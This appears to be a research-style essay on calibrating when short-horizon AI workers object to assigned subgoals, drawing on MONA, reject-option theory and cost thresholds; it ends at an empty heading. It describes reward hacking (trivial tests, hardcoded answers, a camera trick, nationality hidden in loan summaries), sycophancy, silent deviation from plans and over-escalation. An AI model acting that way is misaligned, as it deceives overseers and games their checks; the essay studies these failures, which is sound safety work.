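# Calibrating how often short-horizon AI workers object to assigned subgoals

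## What the worker decides, and why it is graded at once

AI developers often have a planner, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, split a long project into subgoals and give each one to an AI worker. Some of those subgoals are mistakes, often because the planner did not know about something the worker can see in the files. Before starting the work, the worker can object by telling the planner to change or drop the subgoal and giving a reason. But objections take up the planner's time, and a planner who gets too many will stop reading them. Calibration means that the worker objects only when a flaw is likely enough to justify the interruption.

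The difficulty is greatest with a short-horizon worker, an AI model trained only on the reward for its current step and never on what happens later. A person or a model scores the worker's choice to object or comply as soon as the worker makes it, before anyone knows how the project will turn out. Anything this training teaches the worker about when to object comes from that immediate score.

In a coding project, for example, the planner might tell the worker to migrate a customer table to a new format and then delete the old table. While reading the code, the worker finds a query in the billing service that references the old table. The query may run every night, in which case deleting the table will break billing, or it may be a leftover that nothing calls any more. The worker can't tell which from the files, but it has to either carry out the migration or object to it.

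### Four possible outcomes

A subgoal is flawed if a well-informed planner would withdraw or change it after hearing about the problem. Here, that depends on whether billing still reads the old table.

| | Billing still reads the old table (flawed subgoal) | Billing no longer reads it (sound subgoal) |
|---|---|---|
| **The worker objects** | Justified objection: the planner postpones the deletion | Spurious objection: the planner spends time confirming that all is well |
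| **The worker migrates the table** | Silent compliance: billing breaks | Correct compliance: the project moves on |

The state of the billing service determines which column a case falls in, regardless of how good the worker's reasons were. A careful, specific objection that cites a real line of code is still spurious if the planner moved billing to the new table last week. A worker that deletes the old table without looking at the billing code is still counted as complying correctly if the table happens to be unused.

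A single case is therefore weak evidence about calibration. Over many subgoals, two numbers describe the worker's behaviour: the hit rate (the share of flawed subgoals it objects to) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound subgoals it objects to). Both are needed, because a worker could get a perfect hit rate by objecting to everything or avoid all false alarms by never objecting. How sure of a flaw the worker should be before it objects depends on how much harm each outcome does.

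The table omits another option. The worker might do a different job without telling the planner, for instance by keeping the old database table and reporting the migration as finished. Even if billing keeps working, this is closer to silent compliance than to objection, because in both cases the planner doesn't learn of the worker's concern.

### Why the reward stops at the current step

Grading the worker's decision at once means ignoring later events, such as billing failing a week after the migration, even when they seem to be strong evidence that the worker should have objected. The main justification for this comes from work on reward hacking. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood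 it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. A single-step hack is one undesired action that receives a high reward. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy that earns its return only when at least two steps are combined. They consider multi-step hacks much harder to catch, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks.

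In ordinary RL, training pushes the model to pick the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the project and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make distant rewards count for less. Myopic training deletes the sum and keeps only $r(s_i,a_i)$, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to zero. Alone, that would give a worker with no reason to care whether its work is useful later on. MONA therefore adds a second term, and the model maximises

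$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the ordinary immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an approval reward: an overseer's estimate, made now, of how much the action improves the prospects of the rest of the project. There are several ways to construct that estimate, some much safer than others.

In the migration, $s_i$ is the instruction and the code the worker has read, and $a_i$ is either the objection or the migration. Under ordinary RL, an objection gets credit for everything that follows from it, including the planner's reply, the next subgoal and the final verdict on the project. Under MONA, its reward is the grader's immediate assessment, and later events don't change it. Foresight still enters through the grader's judgment. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, their blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward", as opposed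 to the "foresight-via-optimization" that ordinary RL supplies.

An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if its action can affect that quantity and, through it, the agent's own reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the current immediate reward and the current approval. A short-horizon worker therefore gains nothing from an objection that nudges the planner towards easier subgoals next week. It can still gain from an objection that impresses the grader today, because it has a control incentive over the current approval.

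Their test-writing experiment shows the effect the deleted sum can have. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The researchers prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. A grader model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then earned reward for code that passed those same tests.

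Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests by about 500 training steps. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it submitted the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model received the same rewards at each step, and the only difference was that the reward for the code no longer reinforced the choice of tests. It earned less measured reward, but its code sorted the list and it did better on the separate tests. The pattern held over ten random seeds.

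Writing tests and raising objections are both early moves that shape how later work will look. A long-horizon worker could learn to object to demanding subgoals because the replacements tend to be easier to pass. This is an inference, since the experiment contained no objections, but the mechanism would be the same as for tests.

### Why the project's success cannot serve as the grade

Grading each objection only after the project has succeeded or failed brings the problem back, even if the worker still learns from one step at a time. The approval term would then carry information about every later state, so an objection that steered the project towards a better-looking result would score well whether or not anyone understood why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole project and assigns its final reward to the first step,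 the method becomes ordinary RL.

They also have evidence from a second experiment, which used a milder version. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They based the summary's approval score on the result of a loan decision made by a frozen model (one that no longer learns). Although optimisation still covered a single step, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. This did not happen when the approval score did not use the decision's result.

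The grader therefore has to judge an objection by how good it seems when the worker raises it. A worker trained on results would eventually be penalized for the billing failure and for needless delays, though the signal would be noisy. A short-horizon worker is penalized for neither unless the grader's score accounts for them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval it receives equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy. A short-horizon worker could therefore, in principle, object at exactly the right rate, but only if the grader's score captured exactly what each objection was worth.

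Present evidence makes it hard to say how much harm a worse approver does. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a test of this in a small grid world from the original work, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the released MONA data, ordinary RL ended with the camera trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in none. When Heath replaced the perfect approver with one learned from examples, the best run still showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. The training runs were very short, at most 3,072 steps where the original used about a million, and mostly used a single random seed. Heath attributes the result to undertraining and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is weak evidence about learned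 approval in general, but it does show why an absence of hacking doesn't mean the approver is good.

### Pleasing the grader in one step

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot picks the reply that matches the user's beliefs over the true one. They also report that in their own test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the stored answer, although a penalty on long code kept this from being the best strategy.

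Both calibration errors fit the definition of a single-step hack. Suppose the worker estimates a 20% chance that billing still reads the old table, and the grader does not check the billing service. One grader gives 1 point to any objection that cites a real line of code and half a point to a finished migration. The worker then scores highest by objecting, even if the chance is only 2%. Another grader gives 1 point to the finished migration and half a point to an objection. The worker then scores highest by deleting the table, even if the chance is 90%. The numbers are invented, but any grader that always scores one action higher has this effect. In each case the worker gets the whole reward from a single action, so shortening the horizon cannot help.

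Short-horizon training does not reduce the calibration problem. It stops the worker from using objections to steer the project, but the worker still has a strong incentive to use them to influence the grader.

Farquhar and colleagues answer the general worry by saying that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent, and they advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. This seems right for spurious objections, because the worker has made a specific written claim and someone can check whether billing uses the table. Silent compliance is harder to catch because there is no claim to check. A grader looking at a clean migration has to find the problem unaided, and it may know less about the code than the worker does. The error can also do harm. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behaviour, which fits a needless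 objection but not the deletion of a table that billing needs.

MONA removes an incentive, but this does not guarantee how a model will behave, since the model may have picked up a goal or habit from some other part of its training. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems much more capable than today's. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. The grading problem, however, arises wherever a developer scores objections before the results are in, whatever the reason.

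### Workers that can already ask for a different subgoal

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, POrchestra, in which workers can choose between objecting and complying. An orchestrator model acts as the planner and hands subgoals to worker models called sub-agents. A sub-agent can use its tools, or it can pause and return control with one of three answers. It can answer "finish" to hand in the result, "stop" to abandon the current path, or "revise" to ask the orchestrator for a change. The change may be to resources, such as tools or the number of steps allowed, or to the subgoal itself, which the sub-agent can ask the orchestrator to reduce, expand, remove or break up. Each message has fields for the current state of the work, the request and the supporting evidence. The orchestrator then decides whether to agree.

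In the migration, the worker would answer "revise", ask the orchestrator to remove the deletion from the subgoal, and paste in the billing query as evidence.

The option appears to be worth having. Feng and colleagues tested the system on GAIA2, a set of digital-assistant tasks in which circumstances change midway, and switched off each of the four kinds of revision in turn. Switching off changes to the subgoal lowered the success rate the most, by 10.2 percentage points from 55.5%. Removing the evidence field also hurt performance more than removing either of the other two fields, which suggests that the orchestrator needs evidence for a request as well as the request itself.

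POrchestra does not yet provide a calibrated short-horizon worker. Feng and colleagues do not train its sub-agents, which follow written prompts about when to use each answer. They train some orchestrators, partly on whether the whole task succeeded, which is the long-horizon signal that MONA excludes. A "revise" request usually comes during the work, whereas an objection comes before it. The main measures, success rates and running costs, reflect needless requests only indirectly.

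One of their transcripts shows that a prompt can control the timing only loosely. A sub-agent had to find Greenland's estimated 2020 population as Wikipedia gave it at the start of 2021. It made 26 searches and page requests before asking for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, and the next query returned the figure.

### Where the evidence comes from

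Almost none of the published evidence is about short-horizon workers objecting to assigned subgoals. It comes from related tasks, and each inference from those tasks to objections could be wrong.

Studies of abstention test whether a model holds back when it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives AI agents instructions that are ambiguous, contradictory or dangerously irreversible. An agent passes on a contradictory instruction if it explains the conflict and asks for clarification, and fails if it silently drops one of the constraints. That failure looks much like silent compliance, except that the defect is often in the wording of the instruction itself, whereas a worker told to migrate the table could find the problem only by reading the billing code.

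Studies of clarification look at missing information. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a simulated client who has the full requirements, and the agent decides when to stop asking and start building. A worker deciding whether to object faces a similar trade-off between interrupting and guessing, but when it objects, it asks the planner to give something up rather than to supply missing information.

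Research on escalation, where an agent hands a problem back to a person, comes closer to measuring both errors together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) interrupts coding agents' repairs with faults in their environment, then compares agents that have an explicit escalation tool with agents that do not. It counts over-persistence, where an agent continues despite having enough evidence of a lasting barrier, and premature handoff, where it gives up too early or on a fault it could have repaired. But the obstacle in these tests is a broken environment, and the assignment itself may be sound.

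Users complain about both errors too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts their reports of failed delegation into categories that include under-escalation and over-escalation. One user asked for a couple of small refactors, expected to review the changes, and had to roll back work that the agent had pushed without permission. Another complained that an agent over-escalated when it already had the files, clear instructions and explicit permission to edit. These reports show that both errors occur in use, but not how often, because nobody counts the delegations that went smoothly.

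*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) may describe the closest thing to an objection. It studies agents that handle a requirement differently from what the task states. Just before writing code, the agent is asked where it concluded that it could depart from the description, in a message presented as coming from the task's maintainers, who may still revise the task. This can reveal doubts that the agent would otherwise have kept to itself. But because the agent is asked every time, it never has to decide whether to speak up unprompted, which is the decision that calibration is about.

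The remaining evidence comes from training models to criticise finished work, or to keep to a correct answer when a user pushes back. In both tasks the model responds to an existing answer or challenge, while the migration worker has only an instruction and a suspicious line of code.

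## Pricing the two errors and setting a threshold

Once someone has assigned a value to each of the four possible outcomes, a short calculation gives the objection threshold, the probability of a flaw above which the worker should object.

### The cost of each outcome

Correct compliance is the natural baseline, so it costs zero. The other three outcomes each cost something relative to it.

| | Flawed subgoal | Sound subgoal |
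|---|---|---|
| **The worker objects** | $h$: handling a justified objection | $F$: a spurious objection |
| **The worker complies** | $M$: silent compliance | 0 |

$F$ covers the time the planner spends confirming that the subgoal is sound, plus any delay while the worker waits. $M$ covers the damage from carrying out a flawed subgoal and the work of repairing it. $h$ covers the work of reading a justified objection and changing the subgoal.

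If the worker puts the probability of a flaw at $p$, objecting costs $(1-p)F + ph$ on average and complying costs $pM$. Objecting is cheaper when $(1-p)F + ph < pM$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M-h}$$

A justified objection saves $M-h$. If this is zero or less, the formula gives a threshold of 100% or no valid threshold, and the worker should never object.

Suppose that in the database migration the planner needs 10 minutes to check whether billing still reads the old table, a billing failure takes 300 minutes to repair, and a justified objection takes 10 minutes to handle. The threshold is then 10/300, or about 3.3%. A worker that is 96% sure the table is unused should still object, because repairing one billing failure takes as long as thirty needless checks.

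The probability in this rule depends on evidence, but how much weight to give each error depends on priorities. Similarly, Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, propose using signal detection theory to work out how far social and moral values should shift the evidence a scientist demands. A developer who never writes these weights down still sets them through the rewards. For the related task of declining to answer questions, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that a reward of $1$ for a right answer, $0$ for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer implies a confidence threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

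### Chow's rule for rejecting a doubtful case

The same calculation is almost seventy years old. The engineer C. K. Chow worked it out for machines that read printed characters, in two papers reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977). Such a machine can name a character or reject it, passing it on for special handling such as inspection by a person. A rejection is worse than a correct reading but better than a mistake.

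Chow's 1957 paper lets the loss from each decision depend on the true character, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. For each possible decision, the machine adds up the losses, weighted by the probability of each character, and then chooses the decision with the smallest total. With only two "characters", sound and flawed, and two decisions, accept as sound or reject, this becomes the comparison above and gives the same threshold.

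The 1970 paper simplifies the costs to one for every error ($W_e$), one for every rejection ($W_r$) and one for every correct reading ($W_c$). The machine rejects when the probability of the likeliest character falls below $1-t$, where

$$t=\frac{W_r-W_c}{W_e-W_c}$$

For the migration this is (10 − 0)/(300 − 0), again 3.3%. The two versions agree here only because a spurious objection and a justified one both take 10 minutes. When the versions disagree, the 1957 one is correct.

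The analogy to character recognition fails when the worker is certain of a flaw. A machine that is certain a character is a nine can print a nine, so it rejects only doubtful cases. The worker still has to object, because only the planner can change the subgoal. It should therefore object whenever the probability of a flaw is above the threshold, including at 100%.

Chow proved two further results that carry over to objections when both kinds of objection carry the same penalty. The first is that, at the best threshold, $t$ is the number of errors avoided per additional rejection. With a 3.3% threshold, the thirty objections closest to the threshold prevent about one silent compliance in total, so the worker is not necessarily at fault if its planner finds most objections needless. The second is a way to calculate the error rate without identifying any errors. If the threshold falls slightly,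 the cases that the machine newly rejects each had a probability of error close to $t$, so the number of errors avoided is roughly $t$ times the number of new rejections. Adding these up over all thresholds from zero to the one in use gives the total error rate. This method would be attractive for silent compliance, which leaves no claim for anyone to check.

Both results require accurate probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a modern treatment of Chow's model, notes that a designer can build the rule by plugging estimated probabilities into the formula, but the threshold cannot correct a bad estimate. If a worker reports a 2% chance of a flaw for subgoals that are flawed 10% of the time, it will comply with all of them under a 3.3% threshold.

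### From a threshold to an objection rate

How often a worker objects depends on the threshold, the base rate (the share of assigned subgoals that are flawed), and discrimination (how well the worker tells flawed subgoals from sound ones).

Signal detection theory connects these quantities. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed period and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, applied the theory to human vision and found in two experiments that observers tended towards the behaviour that maximised expected gain. This doesn't show that a language model would adjust its objections in the same way.

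In the simplest version of the theory, everything the worker has noticed about a subgoal reduces to one number, $x$, the strength of the evidence for a flaw. Among sound subgoals, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among flawed subgoals, the variance is the same but the mean is $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the worker can tell flawed subgoals from sound ones. When $d'$ is 1.5, a randomly chosen flawed subgoal has a higher $x$ than a randomly chosen sound one about 86% of the time.

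If the base rate is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a flaw after the worker has seen the evidence:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;e^{\,d'x-d'^2/2}$$

The worker should object when these odds exceed $F/(M-h)$, which is the objection threshold written as odds. Solving for $x$ gives the cut-off

$$x^*=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left[\frac{F(1-\pi)}{(M-h)\,\pi}\right]$$

The false-alarm rate is the area of the sound distribution above $x^*$, and the hit rate is the area of the flawed distribution above it.

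With a 5% base rate, a $d'$ of 1.5 and the costs of the migration, $x^*$ is 0.47. Out of 1,000 subgoals, 50 are flawed and the worker objects to 42 of them, a hit rate of 85%. It also objects to 304 of the 950 sound ones. In total it objects to about 35% of subgoals, and only 12% of its objections concern flawed ones (its precision).

No other threshold would do better given the time lost to each type of error, even though the worker looks badly calibrated. The policy loses an average of 5.7 minutes per subgoal, compared with 10 for a worker that always objected and 15 for one that never did.

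If a spurious objection wastes exactly as much time as a justified one saves, so that $F = M-h$, the threshold rises to 50% and the cut-off to 2.71. With the same ability to spot flaws, the worker should now object to about 0.9% of subgoals. It catches 11% of the flaws with a precision of 64%. A planner would probably find this worker more impressive. But if it kept to this policy where a failure takes 300 minutes to repair, it would lose 13.4 minutes per subgoal, hardly better than a worker that never objected.

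The rows below change one assumption at a time from the first case.

| | Objection threshold | Share of subgoals objected to | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration costs, 5% base rate, $d'=1.5$ | 3.3% | 35% | 85% | 12% |
| Equal net costs ($F=M-h$) | 50% | 0.9% | 11% | 64% |
| Base rate of 1% | 3.3% | 6% | 47% | 8% |
| Base rate of 20% | 3.3% | 77% | 98% | 26% |
| Weak discrimination ($d'=0.5$) | 3.3% | 73% | 86% | 6% |
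| Strong discrimination ($d'=3$) | 3.3% | 13% | 95% | 36% |

No single objection rate is therefore correct for every project, and a rate of 35% could be ideal for one and badly wrong for another that uses the same worker. Changing only the base rate of flaws moves the best objection rate from 6% to 77%, so a worker trained where flaws are common may object far too often where they are rare.

A worker that can't tell flawed subgoals from sound ones can rely only on the base rate of flaws, which is 5%. That is above the 3.3% threshold, so the worker should object to everything. If the two errors did equal net harm, 5% would be far below the threshold and the worker should never object. As the worker gets better at distinguishing flawed subgoals from sound ones, the best objection rate in both cases moves towards 5%. Frequent objection may therefore be the right policy for a worker that can't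 see much of the code, although letting it read more is the better remedy.

A developer needs only rough estimates of the loss from each error, because the average loss changes little with the threshold. Halving the threshold in the first case, to 1.7%, raises the average loss from 5.7 minutes to 6.2, and doubling it to 6.7% raises the loss to 6.4. Yet the objection rate is 52% at the lower threshold and 20% at the higher one. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) describes similar flatness in scoring rules that reward people for accurate probability estimates, and calls it inevitable. The drawback is that the average loss gives only a faint indication of whether a worker objects too much or too little, even when the planner would notice the difference immediately.

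### When the planner stops reading

So far $F$ has been the same for every spurious objection. In practice, the three-hundredth needless check may do more damage than the first, because the planner has started to skim. In hospitals, this problem is called alarm fatigue. Staff who hear many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding. A planner who gets 346 objections per 1,000 subgoals, 304 of them needless, has good reason to do the same.

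Suppose the planner ignores a random half of all objections, spending no time on them, and the worker goes ahead whenever this happens. The threshold stays the same because an ignored objection neither wastes the planner's time nor prevents any damage, so both sides of the comparison shrink by half. But the benefit of allowing objections also halves, from 9.3 minutes saved per subgoal in the first case, compared with never objecting, to 4.6.

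The threshold does move if the ignored objections still cost time, for example because the worker sits idle until the planner dismisses them. When the planner acts on a share $r$ of objections and every objection costs its full amount, the rule becomes

$$p>\frac{F}{F+rM-h}$$

With $r$ at one half, the threshold doubles to 6.7%. If the planner acts on only a fifth of objections, it rises to 16.7%.

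Both examples treat the planner's inattention as fixed, but it matters more if the worker's objections cause it. Suppose a planner reads every objection as long as at least a quarter of them are right, and otherwise reads only half, again spending no time on the rest. The original policy has 12% precision, so this planner reads half the objections and the policy saves 4.6 minutes per subgoal. Raising the threshold to about 11.5% raises precision to 25%. The worker then objects to 11% of subgoals and catches only 56% of the flaws, but the planner reads every objection and the saving rises to 7.3 minutes.

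A harsher planner might read only a fraction of the objections, equal to the fraction that are right. The original policy would then save only 1.1 minutes. The best available threshold would be about 17%, at which the worker would object to 7% of subgoals and save 1.9 minutes. Choosing a better threshold would thus recover only a small part of the loss. Improving the worker's discrimination would help much more.

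These attention patterns are invented, and the best threshold depends heavily on which is closest to the truth. A developer could find out by recording how often planners open objections and how that rate changes as precision falls.

Since the later loss of the planner's attention doesn't affect a short-horizon worker, the grader has to include that loss in the penalty for a spurious objection. In the example of the planner who wants a quarter of objections to be right, raising the penalty from 10 minutes to 38 would produce the better threshold of 11.5%. The extra 28 minutes account for the attention that a spurious objection uses up.

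### Irreversible steps and quieter warnings

The harm from silent compliance depends on how easily someone can undo it. If the old customer table has a backup, and restoring it takes a total of 30 minutes, the threshold for the migration rises to 33%. If nobody can recover the table and rebuilding the data would take 3,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.33%. A single threshold for all subgoals would therefore make the worker object too often in the first case or too rarely in the second.

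Rare disasters matter even when most failures are ordinary. Suppose that 99% of the failures caused by silent compliance take 300 minutes to repair, but 1% destroy records that take 30,000 minutes to rebuild. The average repair time is then 597 minutes, which lowers the threshold from 3.3% to 1.7%. A developer who considered only the typical failure would set the threshold too high.

The worker may also be able to separate the irreversible part of the subgoal from the rest. Migrating the customer table does little harm if billing still reads the old copy, so the worker could object only to the deletion and continue with the other steps while it waits for an answer. A spurious objection then does less harm, because the project doesn't stop.

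An even less disruptive option is to carry out the whole subgoal and leave a note about the concern. The planner learns of the problem while the work goes ahead, so this counts as neither silent compliance nor an objection. Reading a note takes less time than answering an objection. But a note prevents only part of the damage, because the planner may not read it until billing has already failed.

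Suppose a note takes 1 minute to read and, by identifying the cause, reduces the time lost to a billing failure from 300 minutes to 100. An objection still takes 10 minutes whether or not it is justified. For a flaw with probability $p$, the expected time lost is $300p$ minutes if the worker complies without comment, $1+100p$ if it leaves a note, and 10 if it objects. The worker should say nothing when $p$ is below 0.5%, leave a note between 0.5% and 9%, and object above 9%.

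With the earlier 5% base rate and $d'$ of 1.5, the share of subgoals that draw an objection falls from 35% to 15%, and the average loss falls from 5.7 minutes to 4.1. But the worker also leaves a note on 66% of all subgoals. A planner who tires of objections will tire of these notes too, and once nobody reads them, they amount to silent compliance with a written record. The threshold for leaving a note should probably be higher.

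A note has almost no value for an irreversible step. If the deletion destroys the only copy of the data, reading about the concern afterwards does not bring it back. The note adds a minute of reading without reducing the harm from a failure, so the choice is again between objecting and complying.

### How far to trust the planner

People who favour frequent objections from workers can cite evidence that following poor instructions does harm. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs in software projects. The runs covered four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

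Liu and colleagues found that removing the whole plan lowered every model's success rate, but removing a single step could be worse. When they removed only the instruction to reproduce the bug, models that would otherwise have written a test to reproduce it did so less often than with no plan at all, and they fixed fewer bugs. The researchers conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan.

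If the same holds for subgoals, silent compliance does a lot of damage and the objection threshold should be low. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues tested general working methods and gave the agents no way to object. Some of the damage was also specific to DeepSeek-R1, which produced malformed commands in 349 cases without the reproduction step. Those errors had little to do with the merits of the plan.

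When the instructions put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small, a coding model, often wrote the test first anyway. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents chose a workflow that works instead of following the prescribed order. Writing the test first may have been good engineering, but a planner who relied on the prescribed order would not have known that the agent had changed it. If the agent had objected instead, the planner would have known about the disagreement.

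The same experiments also support deference, because the standard plan helped even models that followed it loosely. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan less than the other models did, but performed much worse without it. A worker that objected to every step it would not have chosen itself could have lost useful guidance.

A plan that is sound in general can also be wrong for a particular bug. Across repeated runs, Liu and colleagues found some issues that each model reliably solved only without the plan: 4 for GPT-5 mini, 4 for DeepSeek-V3, 7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Devstral-small. In the cases they inspected, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test because the plan demanded one, then repeatedly patched and tested without success. They caution that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training. Still, repeated failure like this is specific evidence against an instruction,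 and a much better reason to object than a general preference for working differently.

The main argument for deference is that the planner often knows things the worker does not. For example, the planner may have moved billing to the new table last week and given the order for that reason. When making its estimate, the worker should therefore count the assignment itself as evidence that the subgoal is sound.

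Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the code alone suggests a 50% chance that billing still reads the old table. Suppose also that planners check billing 90% of the time before ordering a deletion, and never order one if the check shows that the table is in use. An unused table always leads to the order, whereas a table in use leads to it only when the planner skips the check. Given that the order arrived, the chance that billing still reads the table is

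$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx 9\%$$

The planner's diligence lowers the worker's estimate from 50% to 9%, but that is still well above the 3.3% threshold, so the worker should object. If planners check 99% of the time, the estimate falls to about 1% and the worker should go ahead. How much the worker should defer therefore depends on how likely the planner is to have considered this particular problem, and the planner's general competence is only a rough guide to that. An instruction that mentions the billing service is good evidence that the planner considered it. If the planner is another AI model without access to the billing code, it probably hasn't considered the problem at all.

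The worker must also avoid counting the planner's judgment twice. A base rate measured on assigned subgoals already reflects the planner's usual care, because the planner weeds out many bad ideas before assigning subgoals. If the worker starts from a 5% base rate and then lowers its estimate because planners are usually careful, it will comply too often. Only evidence specific to the case, such as a sign that the planner knew about the query, justifies an estimate below the base rate.

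## Grading an objection without waiting for results

The calculations of the best threshold assumed that someone knows which subgoals are flawed. In training, the grader needs to know whether a subgoal is flawed to score the worker's choice, and it can't learn this from the project's outcome.

### Justified objections and lucky ones

Whether a subgoal is flawed depends on the facts when the planner assigns it. Suppose billing reads the old customer table only on the last day of each month, and the project closes on the 20th. An objection to deleting the table would be justified, even though the project would finish before the deletion caused a fault. Now suppose billing moved to the new table last week, the worker objects anyway, and the migration then fails because a disk fills up. The objection may seem justified after the failure, but it was spurious because billing no longer used the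 old table.

When flaws are rare, such mislabels can outnumber the flaws correctly identified. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 subgoals are flawed, and 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones run into visible trouble before the project ends. A grader that relied on visible trouble would label 125 subgoals as flawed, including 95 sound ones, and would miss 20 flawed ones. It also couldn't grade an objection that led the planner to cancel the deletion, because nobody would find out what the deletion would have done.

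The grader should instead check whether anything in billing still depends on the table. This check can be slow. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval in training to come from methods such as prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome of the agent's action. The grader can therefore spend a week reading query logs and talking to the billing team, but it can't wait to see whether billing breaks.

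### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval reward, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the first, the overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves and approves an action only if it would help them. The planner in the database example would imagine completing the migration by hand, and would reward the objection if knowing about the billing query would help. This method is very safe but restrictive, because the worker gets no credit for anything the planner couldn't use.

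In the second way, the grader assumes that the worker will carry on with the project, reads the billing query, and estimates how useful the objection is without observing what happens next. The overseer doesn't need to be capable of the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

Third, the overseer can delegate the prediction to someone better informed, such as a research team or the traders in a prediction market. But a good predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that the agent will get it in an undesirable way. For example, if the planner asks a billing engineer whether the project will pass its final review, the engineer might truthfully say yes without adding that it will pass because the objection will get a difficult subgoal cancelled. A narrower question, such as whether billing reads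 the table, leaves less room for this.

The fourth way uses results. After the worker objects or complies, the overseer completes the project in an accurate simulator or the real environment and bases the approval on the resulting reward. The planner could do this on a copy of the company's systems. The worker can't count on its own later actions, but it can still gain by nudging the planner towards choices that happen to score well.

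The fifth way is to have the AI worker itself complete the project in the simulator. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be much the same as in ordinary RL. Even an imperfect simulator gives the worker no reason to exploit features of the real system that the simulator lacks. The sixth way is ordinary RL, which runs the real migration to the end and passes the final reward back to the objection.

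### What happened when results entered the score

Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment is an example of the fourth method. In it, approval based on a frozen model's decisions led a summariser to convey applicants' nationality through its tone. The researchers confirmed that nationality was driving the decisions by changing only the nationality in each application.

Such a summary can look harmless, as a transcript from their ordinary RL run shows. The applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the model described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income.

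Freezing the decision-maker prevents the two steps from developing a code together, but the summariser can still exploit the decision-maker's existing habits. Farquhar and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary RL too. Early in training, a frozen model that read the agent's summaries scored almost as well as the agent did when making the decisions itself. Later in training, the agent learned to read its own hints better than the frozen model could.

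The same thing could happen with objections, although no worker in this experiment raised any. Suppose a grader shows each objection to a frozen planner model, runs the rest of the project on a copy of the system, and rewards the worker if the project passes. The worker could learn to sound alarmed about difficult subgoals and calm about easy ones. Every sentence in its objections might be true, so checking them for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem.

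We don't yet know how steadily safety declines along the list of six. Heath built interchangeable approvers for the camera grid world, including perfect, noisy, misspecified and learned ones. The learned approver scored each action by the estimated probability that it belonged to intended behaviour minus the estimated probability that it belonged to hacking. Heath left the fourth and fifth methods, where the loan result predicts trouble, for future work.

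An approver that doesn't use outcomes can still judge badly. In the same grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that short-sighted training avoided hacking better with no approval than with very noisy approval.

### The case for hindsight

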